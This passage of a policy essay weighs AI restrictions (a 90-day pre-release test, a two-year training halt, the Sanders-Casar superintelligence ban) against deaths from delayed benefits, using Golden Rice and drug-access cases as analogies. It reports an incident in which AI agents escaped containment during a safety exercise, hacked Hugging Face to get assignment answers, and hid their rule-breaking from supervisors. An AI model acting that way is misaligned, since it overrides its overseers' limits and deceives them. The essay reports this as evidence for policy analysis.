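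When a decision is hard to reverse, waiting for more information has value, so a government may reasonably hold back a product even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. In their main calculation, Wesseler and Zilberman used the rice's health benefits and the fact that India had not approved it to estimate how large the government must have believed the costs to be. They arrived at a figure of at least $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's influence.

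The estimated health benefit was modest. An earlier study by Alexander Stein and colleagues had estimated that India lost 2.3 million healthy years annually to vitamin A deficiency, so 1.4 million over a decade is only about 6% of the total. The weak assumption is that the rice was ready and only the lack of approval kept it from farmers.

Golden Rice was not ready for farmers. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. When the International Rice Research Institute tested a version bred for farmers in the Philippines, it yielded less than the local varieties. Indian breeders who crossed the same genetic insertion into Swarna, a popular local rice, got stunted, pale plants because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes. Regulatory approval could not have fixed that defect, and few farmers would have planted the resulting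 rice.

Supporters of the rice reply that regulation helped to cause these problems. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, blamed most of the wait on special rules for genetically modified crops. Because approval covers one particular insertion, developers had to commit early to a few candidates, and an unlucky choice set them back years. This is a fair point, but it makes the delay harder to divide between causes. If regulation accounted for half of it, the Indian estimate would fall to about 700,000 life years, which is still a great loss but half the number that campaigners quote.

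Among young Filipino children, the rate of vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, without any Golden Rice. An estimate of deaths from delaying the rice has to leave out children who got vitamin A from other sources, such as capsules. An estimate of deaths from slowing AI likewise has to leave out people who would have been saved by treatments that would have arrived without AI.

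The Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting, in July 2021, and farmers harvested a crop the next year. MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, then joined Greenpeace and others in petitioning for a writ of *kalikasan*, a court remedy that protects Filipinos' constitutional right to a healthy environment. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. It cited conflicting scientific views, invoked the precautionary principle, and barred commercial planting until the government submitted proof of safety. Government agencies contested the ruling, but it stopped the planting already under way.

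By then food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines had found the rice safe to eat. The ruling is the best example here for people who fear that precaution will keep useful technology from the poor. By 2024, at least in the Philippines, the delay could no longer be excused by saying the rice was not ready. A demand for proof of safety can also be impossible to satisfy if any scientific disagreement counts against the product. Because the Philippines is a party to the Covenant, a mother whose child lacked vitamin A could have argued under the Article 4 test that monitored planting and labels on the rice would have addressed the court's concerns with less harm to her child.

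### Risk to oneself and risk to others

In the two drug cases, patients asked to risk only their own lives, with their doctors' support, and they lost. At first sight, a similar claim about AI looks hopeless, because a court that will not let dying patients endanger themselves is unlikely to let claimants endanger many other people.

The Strasbourg judges did mention a harm to others. Patients who can get a drug outside a trial may not join the trial, so later patients wait longer to learn whether the drug works. But the governments also relied heavily on protecting the applicants from their own desperate choices, a reason that many people dislike and that would be a poor defence of an AI delay. The minister has a better defence, which is that people who never agreed to the risk have a claim to safety, but he has to show that the risk exists. The company's tests on biological weapons give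 him a kind of evidence that opponents of Golden Rice never had.

Drug regulators also have a settled series of trials that a product can pass, which AI regulators lack. The Alliance's members could say which trial their drugs had passed and which ones remained. Bulgaria would have admitted the cancer product as soon as another country authorised it. A company told to wait until its AI system is "safe", with no agreed test for safety, is in a worse position than the makers of those drugs. A court that upheld the drug rules might scrutinise such an order more closely.

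The drug cases also don't show that governments must be cautious. The American judges left elected politicians to balance access against safety, and the politicians then widened access. The Strasbourg court let Bulgaria have a strict rule while other European countries kept looser ones. A government that decided to release the AI system could ask courts for the same deference. People who feared the system would then have to ask a court to overrule the government, and people in that position won in the Philippines.

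## Three AI restrictions tested against both claims

A judge ruling on an AI restriction would ask what the government had forbidden, for how long and on what evidence. The answers differ greatly for a 90-day safety test, a two-year halt on training and a permanent ban. The test and the halt are hypothetical, while the ban comes from a bill in the US Congress. The Covenant does not bind the United States, so suppose that Canada, which it does bind, passed all three.

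### A 90-day safety test before release

Under the hypothetical rule, a company that has finished training a very capable general model must hand it to government testers and wait 90 days before selling it. The nearest real proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a company could not deploy an advanced system without joining a federal testing programme, and would pay at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule. Testers would attack the system's safeguards at least as hard as real users do. They would also look for help with weapons, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming and loss of control, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the development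 of superintelligence.)

Preventing an epidemic or a mass cyberattack clearly serves the general welfare. The government needs evidence that models of this kind can be dangerous, but it doesn't have to prove beforehand that a particular model is, since the test exists to find out. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) provides some evidence, reporting that researchers had used AI to develop new viruses and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed incidents in which models went rogue. OpenAI itself slowed the release of its Astra model that August, which makes it harder for a developer to call a short delay unreasonable.

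A milder measure would be to publish standards and trust companies to follow them. Common Dreams reports that a bill called the Stop Rogue AI Act takes this approach, with voluntary federal guidelines for deploying AI agents. Representative Greg Casar objects that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). A better alternative would be to put outside inspectors in the company during training, so that most of the testing was done by the time the model was finished. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* already defines "independent verification organizations". If such inspectors could find the same faults in 30 days, the Article 4 test would not allow the government to take 90.

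The burden on patients is small. Under the earlier made-up figures, delaying one company's system for a year would lead to about 47,000 deaths, so a 90-day delay would lead to about 11,600. The rule restricts the sale of a model but lets the company continue its research, so the strict burden of justification for limits on the content of research does not apply. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights suggests that states may need to assess the human rights impact of risky applications, and a safety test could be part of that assessment.

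If the testers miss their deadline, the company should be free to release the model unless the testers have found a specific danger. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also has a useful review provision, which gives the government 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation on permanent oversight, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

Someone who believes that restrictions wrong the people AI would save can accept this test, because Flanigan and Barnett both take dangers to third parties into account. Someone who puts safety claims first will demand it. On the sharing view, the 90 days matter much less than whether small developers and poorer countries can afford to take part, so the government should pay for the tests and publish the results.

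### A two-year halt with medical AI exempt

Now suppose governments agree to stop companies from training any general system more capable than those already on sale. Existing models stay in use, and specialised medical AI is exempt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar agreement, although it would last only until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. It would halt dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications".

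The evidence has to be stronger here because the systems that worry the governments do not exist yet. Their best evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. (Not For Private Gain puts the number in the attack at about 700.) The agents told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide it. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its models, but it doesn't show that the next generation would kill anyone. On its own, it supports better containment more directly than a halt.

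But it also provides the best answer to a patient who asks why the 90-day test would not be enough. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an exercise the company was running itself, and a test before release cannot prevent harm that happens before the test. If the governments can show that training and internal use are themselves dangerous, they have a reason to restrict them. If the danger begins only when customers get the model, the halt fails the Article 4 test because a milder measure would work.

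The halt also interferes with research, because companies that can't train larger models can't find out what those models can do. A government lawyer might call this a limit on method, since scientists could still study smaller and existing models. That argument is reasonable, but a careful government would assume that the strict burden applies. It could lighten the burden by licensing a few large training runs for safety research in secure facilities.

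The medical exemption is hard to write because if the law exempts anything with a medical purpose, a company can describe a general model as a tool for drug discovery. A protein-design model might also help someone design a virus. A limit based on computing power avoids arguments about purpose. The pause in the American bill, for example, would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). ESM3, a large protein-design model from 2024, used about a tenth of that, so the pause would not cover it, whether or not it counted as medical. Some tools under the limit would still need their own safety checks.

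Even with the exemption, patients lose any discoveries the next general models would have produced. The earlier made-up estimate for a one-year worldwide slowdown, which also exempted specialised AI, was about 4.7 million deaths. Two years would roughly double that to 9.3 million. The governments could justify this very heavy burden only if the halt lastingly reduced a grave risk. They should review the evidence after a year, and the halt should end after two unless legislatures vote to renew it.

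Barnett would probably reject the halt because he thinks extinction is very unlikely. But he was willing to accept a year's delay in exchange for ten percentage points of safety, so someone with his values and Geoffrey Irving's estimate of the danger could support it. Those who put safety claims first would support the halt if training imposes an intolerable risk on people outside the company, and would count the patient's losses only if they were very large. For someone who cares mainly about sharing, the answer would depend on what happens during the two years. The halt could leave poorer countries better off if governments use the time to fund medical AI and build computing centres in those countries, but not if it merely protects the leading companies from competitors.

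### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced systems. According to Stan, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

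The bill also bans "precursor" systems, which may be its most far-reaching provision. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the text. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers, deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The article points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack computers and automate AI research. If that description is accurate, the bill would outlaw systems that people already use.

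Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". But neither Roll Call's account nor *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, mentions an exemption for medicine or research. The listed characteristics concern what a system can do, regardless of its intended use. A model that designs antibodies for a cancer laboratory could therefore be illegal if it could also help design a pathogen.

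The bill's aim is legitimate, but the evidence supports some parts better than others. A government needs little evidence to ban a system that can destroy humanity, because the definition already describes the danger. The other definition would cover even a perfectly safe system that outperformed people at most tasks. To ban that, the government has to rely on forecasts that nobody will be able to control it. Some people in the industry make such forecasts. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also supports the bill, but his reason is that superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong", which is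 a good argument for caution but a poor one for giving up the good outcome permanently.

Sanders's own office had quoted a less restrictive measure six months earlier, in a draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The bill cites the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who called for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Their prohibition would give people the same protection while superintelligence is dangerous and would let patients benefit once it is not. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, takes a similar position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

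Marcus's objection to acting alone also matters for proportionality. If other countries built superintelligence anyway, the ban would harm patients at home while making the people around them only a little safer. The sponsors partly answer this by requiring the new department to seek international agreements.

How much patients would lose depends on the precursor clause. On a narrow reading, chartered companies could keep improving AI up to the forbidden level, and patients would lose only what superintelligence alone could provide. On Reason's reading, a hospital or laboratory might have to give up a model it was already using. That would resemble taking away the net under a falling man, and would also count as a retrogressive measure. If the ban ended all the medical gains from advanced general systems, the same made-up figures imply 9.3 million deaths for every year those treatments would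 otherwise have been available, or 465 million over 50 years.

A permanent ban might also leave in place some dangers that superintelligence could have removed. Bostrom argues that superintelligence under human control could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

The ban severely restricts research because it covers development and funding as well as use. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. A scientist unsure whether her model had a forbidden characteristic might abandon lawful medical work.

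The ban therefore fails the Article 4 test as a permanent measure, and all three positions count against its permanence. For those who think restrictions wrong the people AI would save, a permanent ban is the clearest wrong of the three restrictions. On the sharing view, the ban treats people equally in one sense, because it withholds the same benefits from everyone, but it conflicts with the duty to advance science. Even those who put safety claims first have no reason to want a ban that outlasts the danger, because nobody has a safety claim against a safe system. They do have reason to support Hinton and Bengio's version. The bill's pause and charters, without the precursor clause, also come much closer to passing the test.

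### Does a death from delay cancel a death from catastrophe?

Much of the discussion so far compares numbers of deaths, which might seem to concede the symmetric offset. The table uses the same made-up figures and a world population of 8.3 billion. Its third column gives the lasting cut in extinction risk that each measure needs if every life counts equally. The last column counts a death from exposure to a dangerous system three times as heavily as a death from delay, as someone who agrees with Foot might.

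| Measure | Deaths from delay | Cut in extinction risk needed | If exposure counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day test of one system | 11,600 | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Two-year worldwide halt | 9.3 million | 1 in 900 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Ban lasting 50 years | 465 million | 1 in 18 | 1 in 54 |

Each life has the same value however it is lost, but it doesn't follow that a death from delay cancels out a death from an AI catastrophe. Besides the difference between endangering people and blocking help, five things might make the two kinds of death count differently.

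While a government delays a general AI system, it can still help patients by paying for existing drugs and funding specialised medical AI. People exposed to an uncontrolled system have fewer alternatives, though stockpiled vaccines would help against some epidemics. This difference is a strong reason to treat the two groups' claims differently, except in the case of a patient whose cancer only a more powerful model could help to cure.

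The argument from irreversibility is also strong, but only for the largest disasters. Every death is irreversible, including that of a patient who dies because AI was delayed. Extinction differs because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, whereas a society that delayed AI for too long could change its policy and still save people who fell ill later. An epidemic that killed a million people would be horrific, but the survivors could still correct the policy.

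Compensation matters mainly for economic losses. If a delay leaves someone poorer for a year, the government can pay her. It can't compensate someone who dies because of the delay, and paying her family does not repair her loss. It can't compensate people killed in a catastrophe either, so the possibility of compensation does little to distinguish deaths caused by delay from deaths caused by catastrophe.

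The calculation of expected deaths already includes the number of people exposed, so giving those deaths extra weight because so many people were exposed would count the same fact twice. The number matters separately for consent, since a company can ask a hundred volunteers to accept a risk but can't ask everyone alive.

Doctors know roughly how many patients die of cancer each year, but nobody knows how many of them the delayed system would save. The chance of a catastrophe is even less certain, but that justifies neither treating it as zero nor assuming the worst. The uncertainty supports a short delay that will produce information, such as the 90-day test, much more than a long one in which nobody studies anything.

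So the symmetric offset is wrong as a general rule, but correcting it settles fewer disputes than one might expect. Tripling the weight of exposure changes the required risk reduction by a factor of three, and people's estimates of the risk differ by far more than that.

### If the pause never ends

The strongest reason to distrust a temporary halt is that it may last much longer than planned. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could fail, and warns that poorly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good". If there is a 10% chance that the two-year halt lasts 50 years, its expected death toll rises from 9.3 million to about 55 million (0.9 × 9.3 + 0.1 × 465), and the cut in extinction risk needed to justify it rises from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 150. A longer halt might also make people safer, but not if safety research had stopped.

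Katja Grace sees little danger of this, and there is some support for her view. The more AI could do for patients, the more pressure voters, companies and rival governments would put on politicians to restart development. Even the people who want the strictest halt don't necessarily want it to last for ever. Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Still, the pressure might be weaker than Grace expects, because people who die for lack of an undiscovered drug don't know that it could have saved them.

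Some past halts to research or industry ended within a few years, while others have lasted for decades. In 1974 American biologists asked colleagues to suspend some gene-splicing experiments, and most of the work resumed the next year under safety rules. The US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. But a California law of 1976 barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and it was still in force in 2025. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, with a review due by 1990, and the halt has never ended. Four cases can't establish a rule, and protecting whales is a good reason to keep a halt going. But the two short pauses ended when scientists or officials agreed on safety rules, whereas ending the long ones required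 a distant condition to be met or a new vote.

By that standard, some American proposals are badly designed. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that would continue the halt on building data centres until a new law "expressly terminates the moratorium". A minority able to block legislation could keep the halt in place indefinitely. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end when the new department is fully staffed, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

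An automatic end date reverses this, because people who want the halt to continue must win a vote and show evidence that it is still needed. That fits the Committee's rule that a retrogressive measure may last only as long as necessary. Supporters of a halt can reasonably fear that the date will arrive before the safety work is done. Keeping the 90-day test in force after the halt expires would reduce that danger, and if a system failed the test, the legislature would have new evidence for another halt.
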